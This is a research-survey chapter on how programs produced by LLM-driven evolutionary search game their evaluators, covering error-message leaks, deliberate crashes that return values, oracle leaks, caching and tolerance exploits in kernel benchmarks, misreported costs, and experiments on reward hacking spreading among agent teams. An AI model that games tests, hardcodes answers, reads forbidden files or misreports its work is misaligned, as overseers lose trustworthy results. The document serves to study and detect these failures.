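*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) contains the most thorough published check for this kind of leak. Its system puts a language-model agent in charge of each island and lets the agent run experiments between submissions. The paper compares this system with OpenEvolve and with a "No-analysis" version without experiments, on online bin packing and job-shop scheduling (choosing which waiting job a free machine does next). The agents knew how the test instances were generated but could not see the instances themselves.

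The researchers audited the code, feedback and recorded model reasoning from all 90 reported runs and from 13 earlier attempts that they had repeated after technical failures. At the time, a failed evaluation returned the error message and a traceback, which lists the lines of code that led to the error. For 120 of the 131 failures in the reported runs, this feedback included the location of the evaluator's file on disk. No program or script used it.

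In two runs, however, the agents crashed their programs on purpose to get computed values back. Both were No-analysis runs on bin packing, so the agents had no other way to experiment. One agent checked that its error messages came back, then submitted a program that tried about 150 packing rules on sequences it had generated itself and put the ranking in the error message. The other agent's program ran through the real evaluation and reported its own internal counters at the last step. Neither program returned item sizes or any other data from the hidden instances.

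Three analysis scripts tried to recover the hidden instances directly, for example by testing random seeds until the scores matched, but all three failed. One agent reported that it had found the right seed, but only 1.1% of the item sizes from that seed matched the hidden ones. With 81 possible sizes, guessing would have matched about 1.2%.

Data did leak in a separate experiment on equation discovery. The No-analysis agents were supposed to work from scores alone, but an error message in one run revealed the evaluator's location. Later candidates searched the task's directory, loaded the training data, fitted an equation to it and sent the results back in further error messages. Peng and colleagues replaced this run, restricted the feedback and began rejecting programs that tried to open files. A failed evaluation now returns only the type of error and the line where it occurred, plus an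 explanation if the evaluator itself rejected the program. When they repeated the No-analysis equation runs with these restrictions, 14 submissions tried to extract values and none succeeded. They did not repeat the bin-packing and scheduling runs. The code also still runs without an operating-system sandbox, so their claim that nothing else leaked depends on the audit.

Feedback can help a program pass hidden tests even if the feedback contains none of the test data. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a stricter version of a popular test of GPU kernels, warns that a model told which hidden configurations fail could adjust its outputs for those configurations without fixing the bug. The study could not observe this because it gave each model only one attempt. Ahmed and colleagues' repair experiment comes closer to showing it. More than half of the extra patches that Claude produced from pass-or-fail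 feedback failed the hidden tests.

An evaluator can also reveal answers while a program is running, as in the function-guessing game. Georgiev and colleagues used this game to score AlphaEvolve's programs on about a hundred hidden functions. A program earned 1,000 units for each function it identified. It could spend 1 unit to get the function's value at a point, or 10 units to ask an "oracle", a language model that knew the function, a question. The game ended after five wrong guesses, and the exact coefficients changed between runs.

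At first the evolved programs asked the oracle sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. The oracle, a very cheap model, was instructed never to reveal the function completely, but some phrasings led it to write out the formula, for example 1/(*x* + 6), before answering the question. Programs that used these phrasings scored well, and eventually the best programs differed mainly in how quickly they obtained the formula.

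The researchers then limited the oracle to "yes" and "no" and treated any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the cheap model often got difficult questions wrong. The resulting programs beat a baseline that made no language-model calls, but were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

The exploit stored no answers, so using a hundred functions did not prevent it. The oracle had the same flaw on new functions, so held-out functions would not have revealed the problem either.

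### The model's training data

A language model's training data may include the best known answer to a problem. The model can then write a published formula or list of coordinates straight into a candidate program. If it reproduces the tiling formula from a discussion of the 2025 Olympiad, for example, the program is correct for every *n* and passes every test, even though the search did not discover the formula.

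A verified new record can't be pure recall, because a model that only repeats the literature can at best match published results. A tie could be recall, however, and Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution for most of their 67 problems. Some of these solutions may be real rediscoveries, and others may have been recalled from the literature.

It can be hard to tell whether AlphaEvolve discovered a construction or its underlying model recalled one from training. In four dimensions, its construction of a Kakeya set was the same as a published one, up to trivial changes of variable, except on a three-dimensional part of the space. The researchers had not given AlphaEvolve the paper, and they call the result a great example of finding deep structure. They may be right, but the model could have seen the paper in training. AlphaEvolve also searched for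 small Nikodym sets, which are close relatives of Kakeya sets, and did poorly until the researchers told it what size was possible. It then improved immediately and eventually matched the known size. The hint may have given the search a better target or helped the model recall a published construction.

The obvious remedy is to use a problem whose answer can't be in the model's training data. When Georgiev and colleagues tried logic puzzles by Raymond Smullyan, Gemini seemed to have memorized several of the solutions, so they invented a new puzzle. Three doors hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about the prize behind Door A. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions. Starting from a strategy that was worse than random, AlphaEvolve took a few minutes to find one that guarantees the $110 if the guards answer correctly.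 Because the puzzle was new, the solution can't have been memorized. The technique of asking a guard what he would say if asked something else could have been, but applying known techniques to new problems is a legitimate way to solve them.

The block-stacking trial is a weaker test. The researchers hid the problem's name and the meaning of the score, but a model might still recognise the problem from its scoring code. They also ran no undisguised version for comparison.

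*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) does make that comparison, though for models playing games. It presents tic-tac-toe under its own name and in several equivalent disguises, then measures how often a model picks an optimal move against a perfect opponent. One disguise, labelled "M.Sq", is presumably based on the magic square, with players taking turns to choose numbers from 1 to 9 and winning with three that add up to 15. Models of every tier, from small to frontier, played about as well in the disguised versions as in the ordinary game, and better in M.Sq, so their skill evidently did not depend on the familiar wording. But a model that recognises the disguised game can still use what it remembers, so the study also counted how often the models mentioned tic-tac-toe in their reasoning. A code-search version of this experiment would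 run the same search on a famous problem and on a disguised copy, and record how often the model recognised the copy.

Recall is easier to measure if there is a list of known answers. *LLEMA* (2025) describes an evolutionary search for new materials and counts how many of the proposed compounds are already in the Materials Project, a public database. When the model answered a direct request for high-k dielectrics (a type of insulator), almost 100% of its proposals were in the database. The share remained high when the model could see its earlier proposals and get feedback on them, but fell when the search used several islands. So an evolutionary search can move a model away from answers it already knows, although a compound that isn't in the database isn't necessarily useful.

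Equation discovery has the same problem, because a model may have memorized the law it is supposed to find. Peng and colleagues took twelve equations from the benchmark LLM-SRBench, several of which combine a textbook law with something less familiar. One adds a periodic term to the standard equation for population growth, and another describes an oscillator with a force that depends on the cube root of its speed. A model could recall the textbook part but would have to infer the rest from the data. Using the same model, AgenticEvolve recovered the structure of eleven equations, while an older system, LLM-SR, recovered three after drawing 1,000 proposals per problem, so memorizing the usual forms was not enough. However, Peng and colleagues had no matching set of famous equations for comparison, so these results can't show how much the model's memory contributed.

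Gui counts recall as honest work rather than a fault, since the knowledge is already in the model when the run begins. In one of Gui's runs, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that FFmpeg's later code contained the fix and tried to download it. Gui objects only to the download. This standard is sensible for someone who needs a working repair, but someone measuring whether a search can discover new algorithms would need a stricter one.

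### A cache filled at run time

A program can also start with no stored answers and collect them while the evaluator runs it. It computes and saves the result the first time it receives an input, then returns the saved copy if that input comes up again. This technique, called caching, is a standard way to avoid repeated work. It becomes a shortcut when the score depends on speed and the evaluator repeats inputs only to measure that speed.

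GPU kernel evaluators are especially vulnerable to programs that save and reuse answers. The evaluator checks that a kernel's output matches a reference program's, then scores the kernel by dividing the reference's running time by the kernel's. Individual timings are noisy, so the evaluator repeats them, often on the same data. Suppose the reference and the candidate both need 1 millisecond for a calculation, but the candidate saves its first result and copies it in 0.001 milliseconds on each later call. Over 10,000 timed calls, the candidate averages about 0.0011 milliseconds and gets credit for a 900-fold speedup, although its calculation is no faster than the reference's.

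In Luo and colleagues' early runs on a kernel for mixture-of-experts models, the test program presented the same input at the same memory address each time, and an agent added a cache that recognised it. The reported speedup sometimes exceeded 1,000-fold. The final kernel, written under rules against such tricks, was about 93 times faster than the reference. A very large speedup doesn't prove cheating, though. The same team's token-selection kernel reached a 1,101-fold speedup, largely by skipping the scoring for short sequences.

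In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels written by AI agents, some programs saved their results during the correctness check and could then reuse them in all the timed calls. The benchmark now copies the inputs and also controls where they are stored in memory, so a program can't use an address to recognise data it has already processed.

A program can save its outputs and look them up by the memory address of the input. If the evaluator then puts new data at the same address, the program returns the old answer. *CUDA-L1* (2025) trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write faster kernels, with earlier kernels and their scores in each prompt, much as in evolutionary search. It reports that some of the resulting programs returned saved outputs for inputs that had changed. These programs should have failed the correctness check, but the check allowed small numerical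 differences, and in a few cases the old output was close enough to pass. *CUDA-L1* gives no count of these programs. Its figure of 82 exploits among 250 programs refers to a different trick, in which part of the work ran where the timer did not measure it.

If the check is loose enough, a program can pass without a cache. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) examined KernelBench, the benchmark that *CUDA-L1* used. KernelBench allows an absolute error of 0.0001 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.01 in 16-bit arithmetic. One of its tasks is softmax, which converts a list of numbers into positive fractions that sum to 1. The task's list is so long that the largest fraction is about 0.000004, so a kernel that returns zero for everything passes. Returning zeros also passes a task on matrix norms and, in 16-bit arithmetic only, a third task.

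Returning zero for every input is the simplest hardcoded answer. These exploits appeared in ordinary sampling from a model, with no search or training to reward them. Fresh inputs drawn in the same way wouldn't expose them, because the correct outputs would still be small enough for zero to pass. The evaluator needs a tolerance that scales with the size of the correct output.

Fresh inputs also fail to expose a cache if the evaluator runs each one more than once. The program computes the answer on the first run and returns the stored copy on later runs, just as it did during the search. The source code doesn't contain any suspicious numbers either, because the stored answers exist only while the program is running.

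### Constants tuned to the seen cases

Many good programs contain tuned numbers, such as the bin priorities in FunSearch's packing rule. Each case used in the search shifts these numbers slightly, so the finished program holds some information about every case without storing any one answer. With enough constants, a program can store the answers as fully as a table does. For example, a polynomial with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through any ten points with different inputs, whatever process produced the points.

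Peng and colleagues' equation experiments include an example with only a few constants. Candidates could have up to ten adjustable constants and 30 elements in total, far too few to list the data. One target equation described an oscillator whose spring gradually stiffens, which requires a term that multiplies time by position. The No-analysis search missed this term and chose an equation with two extra cosine waves, whose strengths and frequencies the evaluator had fitted to the training data. Its normalised squared error was 0.0018 on test data from the same range as the training data, but 0.018 on data from outside that range. AgenticEvolve found the right term, and its error was negligible on both.

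*Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026) identifies the main difficulty in equation discovery as "distinguishing structural terms from interpolation artifacts"; getting a low training error is fairly easy. The cosine waves are such an artifact, because they approximate the missing term over the observed range but are unrelated to the oscillator.

Data from outside the range doesn't always reveal the mistake. In three of the twelve problems, the stress on a material depended on both strain and temperature, but the two rose together along the same line in every data set, including the out-of-range one. For one of these materials, AgenticEvolve's equation lacked the correct temperature term but had a test error of only about one part in a trillion, because its other constants compensated for the difference. Only data in which strain and temperature vary independently could show that the equation was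 wrong.

A reader who sees only the finished equation also can't tell how a constant was obtained. The population-growth equation contains a wave with a frequency of about 0.776, which the evaluator's own fitting routine could not find from its usual starting point. The correct value got into programs in three ways. AgenticEvolve's agents had permission to use the training data, so they tried many frequencies on it and wrote the best one into the program. In the final No-analysis run, an agent found the frequency by submitting about 50 trial values and using the scores to guide its search. In the run that the researchers threw out, candidates loaded the frequency from a file they were not supposed to use.

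One tuned table that worked on new cases came from an AgenticEvolve run on bin packing, with item sizes from 20 to 100 and a bin capacity of 150. The agent generated 400 practice sequences and estimated how much space a bin would eventually waste, given the room left in it now. A bin with less than 20 units left will waste all of them, because no item fits. With more room, the expected waste is usually between 7 and 11 units. The agent stored this relationship as 13 numbers, with interpolation between them, and adjusted the numbers to improve the packing on its practice sequences. The program puts each new item in the bin where it reduces the expected waste the most.

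On the hidden sequences, the first version of this rule cut the excess over a theoretical minimum from 6.55% to 5.39%. Like FunSearch's priorities, the 13 numbers depend only on the space left in a bin, and the agent had tuned them without seeing the hidden sequences. On a separate set of 20 standard problems, AgenticEvolve's final programs had an average excess of between 2.9% and 4.1%, depending on the language model, compared with 5.3% for FunSearch's rule. However, those problems had the same distribution of item sizes as the practice sequences, and a table tuned to that distribution might do worse on a different mix of items.

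## How selection spreads a shortcut, and how often it happens

A language model may write a shortcut only once in thousands of attempts. But if that shortcut scores higher than every legitimate program, the search will use it as a parent, and many later candidates will contain it too.

### One shortcut among fifteen programs

How fast a shortcut spreads depends on how the search picks parents and which programs it deletes. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) built twelve versions of the search loop with simple rules that make the arithmetic easy. Their archive (the database of earlier programs) holds 15 programs, and when a sixteenth arrives, the search deletes the lowest-scoring one.

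Suppose the archive contains 14 honest programs that score 0.6 and one program that uses a shortcut and scores 1.0. Each round adds one new program. Children of honest programs score about 0.6, while children of the shortcut program inherit the shortcut and score 1.0. The table shows how long the shortcut takes on average to fill the archive under each of the three rules for choosing a parent.

| Rule for choosing the parent | Chance of picking the shortcut in the first round | Average rounds until it fills the archive |
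|---|---|---|
| Always the top scorer | 100% | 14 |
| By rank: the best program has weight ½, the next ¼, and so on | 50% | 15.6 |
| In proportion to score | 10.6% | 34.9 |

With *j* copies in the archive, the chance of picking one is almost exactly 1 − 1/2^*j* under the second rule and *j*/(9 + 0.4*j*) under the third. The last column is the sum of the average waiting times for *j* = 1 to 14.

Even 35 rounds is a short time in most searches. Afterwards, honest programs can hardly re-enter the population. One that scored 0.9, much better than any of the original 14, would still be the lowest scorer, so the search would delete it at once.

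In practice, some children lose the shortcut. If only 80% keep it, the waiting times rise by a quarter. But a child inherits the lookup table unless the edit changes it. A child without the table gets only the score that the rest of its code earns, and soon drops out of the population.

A shortcut doesn't need a big lead to spread. The first two rules depend only on the order of the scores, so a shortcut that scores 0.61 spreads as fast as one that scores 1.0, provided no legitimate program overtakes it. Under the third rule, the lower-scoring shortcut takes about 48 rounds to spread, compared with 35 for the higher-scoring one. Real improvements spread in the same way, which is why the method works.

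### Partial credit lets a table grow one entry at a time

A search can also build a lookup table gradually. If the tiling problem has five seen cases and the score is the share answered correctly, a program that stores one correct answer scores 0.2, and one that stores four scores 0.8. Each new entry raises the score, so each version can become the parent of the next.

Finding the general formula has no such steps. The formula *n* + 2√*n* is nearly right, exactly 3 too high in all five cases, but it scores 0. The table `{4: 5}` scores 0.2, so a search that has found nothing better will tend to build on the table.

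This works even if the model can't see the answers. Suppose a table has five missing entries and the model guesses each one correctly one time in ten. With partial credit, the search keeps each correct guess, so filling the table takes about 50 attempts on average. If the evaluator gave credit only when all five were correct, the model would have to guess them all at once, which would take about 100,000 attempts. But all-or-nothing scoring would also prevent legitimate programs from improving gradually, and it wouldn't stop a model that can read the answers in its prompt.

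Scoring by the size of the error would help both the formula and the table. After each change to a stored answer, the score would show whether the new value was closer, so the search could approach the correct value gradually instead of having to guess it.

Partial credit also favours programs that combine a general rule with hardcoded answers. If a rule gets three of the five cases right, adding two branches that return the answers to the other two gives the program a perfect score. It then scores higher than a program with a better rule that gets four cases right without hardcoding.

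### A takeover in transaction scheduling

The clearest recorded takeover appears in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether evolutionary search justifies the extra tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) it uses. The study compared three evolutionary methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) with independent sampling, in which the model writes every program afresh from the task description. An evolutionary proposal uses about six times as many tokens as an independent sample because its prompt contains earlier programs. The study replayed 600 runs with gpt-5-mini, 40 for each method on each of five tasks, and each run lasted 200 rounds.

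On one task, programs had to schedule 300 database transactions for the highest throughput. The winning program placed three of them and ignored the rest. It scored 21,277, while the best programs that placed every transaction reached about 4,400. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates received the exploit's score.

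The exploit also changed which method seemed best. At equal token cost, AdaEvolve's best score was 5.06 times that of independent sampling, compared with 1.14 for OpenEvolve and 1.04 for EvoX. Oved and colleagues re-ran the programs and gave credit only to those that placed every transaction. AdaEvolve and OpenEvolve both fell to 1.02. EvoX stayed at 1.04 because all forty of its winners had placed every transaction, so it moved from last place to first. After the audit, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairings of task and method.

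Three of the five evaluators gave high scores to programs that skipped most of the task. The last column is the number of runs whose best program failed the researchers' own check.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs won by such a program |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions placed | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast (planning data transfers between clouds) | No data delivered | 2 of 113 |
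| Cloudcast | Data delivered, but at a false price | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM (scheduling requests to language models) | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

These programs either skipped work or misreported it, and none memorised answers to particular cases. The scheduling exploit would probably work on held-out transactions too.

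The false prices were harder to catch than the missing transactions because the Cloudcast simulator calculated a plan's cost from network data that the program submitted. Running the program again gave the same false cost, so the researchers had to compare the submitted network with the real one. One of these programs had been the best EvoX result on the task, and removing it lowered that method's ratio from 1.08 to 1.05. On PRISM, a check on the share of requests served kept invalid programs out of the comparison. Without it, the best of the forty runs would have been invalid for all three methods.

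The audit that overturned a fivefold lead required re-executing only about six programs out of two hundred. The researchers went through each run in order and re-executed a program only if its score would have beaten the best valid score so far.

### What islands and diversity filters change

Islands can delay a takeover, because a shortcut on one island can't become a parent on another until the system copies programs between them. But systems usually copy the best programs, which favours the shortcut. Suppose one of ten islands has a shortcut. At each reset, the system wipes the five worst islands and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen survivor. The shortcut's island always survives, and the expected number of islands with the shortcut grows from one to two at the first reset, then to roughly four at the second and eight at the third.

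The delay is still useful because programs without the shortcut can keep improving on other islands, and anyone who reads the best program from each island may notice that one is unlike the others. But a user who takes only the highest-scoring program overall still gets the shortcut.

Extra populations also provide more chances to find a shortcut. In the transaction task, 3 of 120 runs (2.5%) ended with the exploit. If every run had that chance, a user who did forty runs and kept the best result would have a 64% chance of getting the exploit. OpenEvolve has both islands and an archive, but its lead on that task was still partly due to invalid programs.

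A diversity filter rejects programs that are too similar to those already in the archive. Sakarvadia and colleagues tried three kinds. The first rejects exact duplicates. The second converts each program into a list of numbers that represents its content, then rejects any program whose list is too close to an existing one. The third asks a language model to judge close cases. On average, the filters made the programs more varied in four of five tasks, but they seldom improved the scores. In circle packing, the average best score fell from 2.44 without a filter to between 2.04 and 2.34 with one.

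The filters' design suggests that they would only partly keep shortcuts out, though the study didn't test this. A strict similarity filter could stop near-copies of a shortcut from filling the archive, but it would still let in the first program to use the shortcut, which is new and has the highest score. Removing duplicates would do even less, because the 69 exploits in the scheduling run were all distinct programs. The language model that judges novelty is asked only whether two programs differ in a meaningful way, not whether either performs the task, and its instructions count changed parameter values as a difference.

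A loss of variety is not good evidence of a shortcut either. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that the programs in a typical run became more alike over time, and so did those in the most successful runs.

### Two more cases from evolved systems code

Sakarvadia and colleagues found another exploit on Cloudcast, using Gemini 3.5 Flash. One program searched the call stack, the list of functions running at that moment, for names like "sim", "eval" and "runner". It then tried to score several plans with the evaluator's own functions and return the best one. This isn't memorisation either, since the program stored no plans. It would try the same thing on a new network but would be of little use in a real cloud, which has no evaluator to call.

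A Cloudcast score is 1/(1 + cost), with the cost in dollars. Genuine programs reached at most about 0.01, which is a cost of $99, while the exploits typically scored above 0.015, which is a cost of less than about $66. The researchers therefore discarded everything above 0.015. This filter is crude because it would miss an exploit with an ordinary score and discard a genuine program that scored above 0.015. They also applied it afterwards, so some of the discarded programs may already have served as parents.

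The study's main recommendation, to generate many programs independently and start the evolutionary search from the best ones, could make a missed shortcut more harmful. Starting this way improved the results of three established systems by 2% to 21%. But if a program in the first batch uses a shortcut, it will probably score among the best, and the search will have it as a parent from the first round.

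The caching experiment by Dwivedula and colleagues raises the question of whether selection is always responsible for shortcuts. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write fifty cache-eviction rules, one per round, with the best earlier rules in each prompt. Each rule had to declare how many bytes of bookkeeping it kept per cached object, and the simulator used this figure to decide whether another object would fit. Some rules declared 16 bytes but used up to 40, so the cache held more than it should have and the hit rate went up.

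The appendix reports this fault in all fifty rules, while the main text mentions only "several", including the best one. If the appendix is right, selection can't have started the fault, because the first rule already had it. The archive would also have held no correct rule for selection to favor. The model may have repeatedly made the same accounting mistake, copied it from earlier rules in the prompt, or both. The score is the same whether or not the false figure was an innocent mistake.

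This loophole doesn't involve memorising the recorded workloads, and it explains only part of the improvement. After the researchers corrected the accounting by hand, the best rule still beat a simple first-in, first-out cache by 1.2% to 13.66%. None of the ten rules that the study's coding agent wrote used the loophole.

### How often models take shortcuts

An exploit can matter even if a model rarely finds it, and the scheduling runs allow a rough estimate of how rarely. The three methods made 24,000 proposals on that task, and three runs ended with the exploit. Because the exploit outscored everything else, it would have won any run in which it appeared, so it arose independently about once in 8,000 proposals. Selection then raised it to more than a third of the candidates in the worst run. By the same reasoning, invalid winners arose about once in 1,000 proposals on PRISM. None arose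 on the two mathematical tasks, where the evaluator checked the output properly.

These figures come from runs with gpt-5-mini. When Oved and colleagues repeated the three systems tasks with gemini-2.5-flash, all 118 winning programs they checked placed every transaction, but three Cloudcast winners misreported their price. With so few cases, the difference in scheduling could easily be due to chance.

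Figures for current models come from outside code search. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents built on 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the tracker's rates for other models: 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, between 16.6% and 44.1% for four open-weight models, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

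The tracker's definition of cheating also covers much more than storing answers. It includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

These rates can't be applied directly to evolved programs, because the tasks involve no evolutionary search and some evaluators have no loophole to find. But even a low rate per attempt can make a shortcut likely in a long search. If each candidate independently had a 0.8% chance of containing a shortcut, a search of 200 candidates would have an 80% chance of producing at least one.

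### Agents that see a cheat accepted

In the calculations so far, a child inherits a shortcut because the edit leaves it in place. A model may also start using a shortcut because it has seen one score well. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments on teams of coding agents. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round.

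Every agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail that test. The instructions told agents not to alter the tests or write special cases for test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, typically with code that recognised the test input and returned the expected wrong value. Such code is a hardcoded answer, so these experiments are closer to the subject of lookup tables than any of the exploits above. Vaid counted a program as honest if it used a general formula that happened to fit the tests.

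Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round, which marked each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Among agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. This comparison could exaggerate the record's effect, because problems that are easy to cheat on will have more cheats in their records. Other experiments avoided this by planting a record and changing one thing at a time.

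In one of these, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record from zero to three and tested three models.

| Model | No cheat shown | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

In teams, 44% of agents cheated with no cheat in view, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When the researchers removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

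Two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it was capable of working out the cheat. However, it was the only Anthropic model in the study, and the ranking may depend on the set-up. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

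Marking a cheat as rejected reduced later cheating but did not stop it. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the cheating rate fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat spreads because it acts as permission and because it supplies a method that works. The rejected cheats support the second explanation, because agents could still learn from them how to pass a test that every correct program failed.

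Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one agent planted in each network cheated in every round. In networks where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. Cheating reached 26% of agents in networks where linked agents mostly shared neighbours, and 34% where the links were random. Separate groups may therefore slow the spread, but the experiment was too small to establish the difference. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the effect depends on the problem.

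Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent explained in the team chat that the test was faulty and cheating was forbidden, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted.

### From teammates' code to parent programs

Vaid's agents solved problems in teams rather than evolving programs, so applying the results to code search is an inference. But a code-search prompt also shows earlier work with its results, and a high score may work like an "accepted" label. The label may not be necessary, since 74 of 84 agents still cheated when Vaid removed the labels but left the rest of the record unchanged. When the record presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt instead of a teammate's, 72 of 84 used it.

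The effect could be stronger in code search. Vaid's agents wrote their own solutions and had to choose to cheat, but a code-search model edits a parent program, and any shortcut in the parent stays unless the model removes it. As a shortcut spreads through the archive, the prompt is also likely to include several programs that use it, and Vaid's agents cheated more when they saw more examples.

The effect may be weaker in most code searches than in Vaid's problems, where no correct program could pass all the tests, so honest agents always failed. In most code searches, a better honest program can still raise the score, so a shortcut is less necessary. A direct test would start two otherwise identical searches, one with an honest parent and one with a parent that contains a shortcut, and count how many children of each use a shortcut.

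If the rates did carry over, they could be used as inheritance rates in the archive of fifteen. Under the rank-based rule, a shortcut that 96% of children keep would fill the archive in about 16 rounds, and one that 58% keep would fill it in about 27. If the model never copied shortcuts, the shortcut would not spread. But the original program with the shortcut would stay at the top of the archive and would be chosen as the parent half the time, and the user would still receive it as the best program unless somebody removed it from the pool.

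## Detection by running the program on cases it has not seen

The most direct way to detect stored answers in the pool's programs is to run each program on inputs that played no part in the search, since a lookup table has no answers stored for them. How well this works depends on how the user chooses the new inputs. Two easier checks, repeating an input and measuring the running time, need no new inputs but reveal much less about lookup tables.

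### Held-out cases from the same source

When the search ends, the user freezes the best program and compares its results on the seen and held-out cases. A pure lookup table scores zero on the held-out cases, and a program that mixes stored answers with a general rule scores only what the rule alone would score. For example, the tiling program with a special branch for *n* = 25 gives the correct 32 tiles for that grid, but on a held-out 36 × 36 grid it gives 70 tiles when 45 are enough.

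Programs that store no answers also usually score lower on held-out cases, because selection favours lucky scores. Suppose a search produces 50 programs that all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the evaluator scores each on 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of five percentage points, so the highest of the 50 will be about 61% on average. On new questions, the winning program will score about 50%.

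*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports a drop of this kind in searches for scaffolds, which are programs that call a language model several times to answer one question. The searches selected scaffolds on about 100 questions, including repeats, from a mathematics competition. On the next year's questions, the selected scaffolds lost more than 10% in accuracy, whichever search method had produced them. The new questions were probably harder, but a hand-written scaffold that takes a majority vote lost only about 5%, so harder questions explain at most about half of the drop. Any user can make this comparison by taking a program that the search did not produce or alter and running it on both sets of questions.

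Noise had a similar effect when Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read Gemini's internal activations and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the search tried about 2,500 designs and reduced the weighted test error from 3.53% for the starting design to 2.53% for the final one. This improvement was smaller than the scores during the search had suggested. The same design gets different errors when training starts from different random values, so the researchers think some of the early progress came from picking lucky runs. To reduce the noise, they had the evaluator train each candidate from several sets of random starting values.

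The test data contained kinds of request that the training and validation data did not, which may also have contributed. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because the candidates were designs rather than finished classifiers, and the researchers retrained them before the final test.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest published comparison of this sort for evolved contest programs. Its data set, EvoTrace, records 121 runs of four search frameworks, including runs on ten C++ problems from the programming contest site AtCoder. The search used public scores, but AtCoder judges entries on private tests. The researchers therefore used the private tests to rescore every program that had held the best public score at some point in its run. The table compares the final program with the starting one for 30 run-problem pairs.

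| Framework | Worse on private tests | Largest losses (over 200 rating points) | Unchanged | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 3 of 9 pairs | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| EvoX | 3 of 8 pairs | none | 5 | none |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2 of 6 pairs | 1 | none | 4 |
| GEPA | 1 of 7 pairs | 1 | 5 | 1 |

In nine of the 30 pairs, the public score rose while the private result got worse. Both improved in another nine, and the private result did not change in the remaining twelve. Pelleriti and colleagues write that two of the four frameworks overfit on at least 30% of their problems. Three frameworks meet that threshold by the counts in the table, but only two do by the study's problem-by-problem listing, which has 35 entries instead of 30. The difference hardly matters with six to ten problems per framework.

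Frameworks could also get opposite results on the same problem. On ahc024, OpenEvolve's final program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 despite a better public score. On another problem, three of the four frameworks overfit. The researchers conclude that the problem predicts overfitting better than the framework does, although 30 pairs is a small sample for this comparison.

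These figures measure overfitting but don't show that any program memorised answers. Six of the nine losses were between 1 and 69 points, which may be noise, and a lookup table would normally lose far more points. In the median contest run, the best program also had about as many lines and numeric constants as the starting program, whereas a table would have added both. The most common type of edit changed the value of a constant, which can fit a program to the public tests without storing any answers. However, the starting programs were long enough to hide a small table.

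The three large losses, of 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points, are harder to interpret because a table, an overtuned rule and a program that crashes on some private tests could all produce the same total. Results for each case would help distinguish these causes. A table is right on seen cases and wrong on nearly all others, while an overtuned rule tends to be slightly worse on many of the others.

### Fresh cases

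Held-out cases are no longer unseen once someone restarts the search because of their results. They can also leak through files or error messages, as the training data did in Peng and colleagues' equation runs. If the cases come from a public benchmark, the model may have seen them in training.

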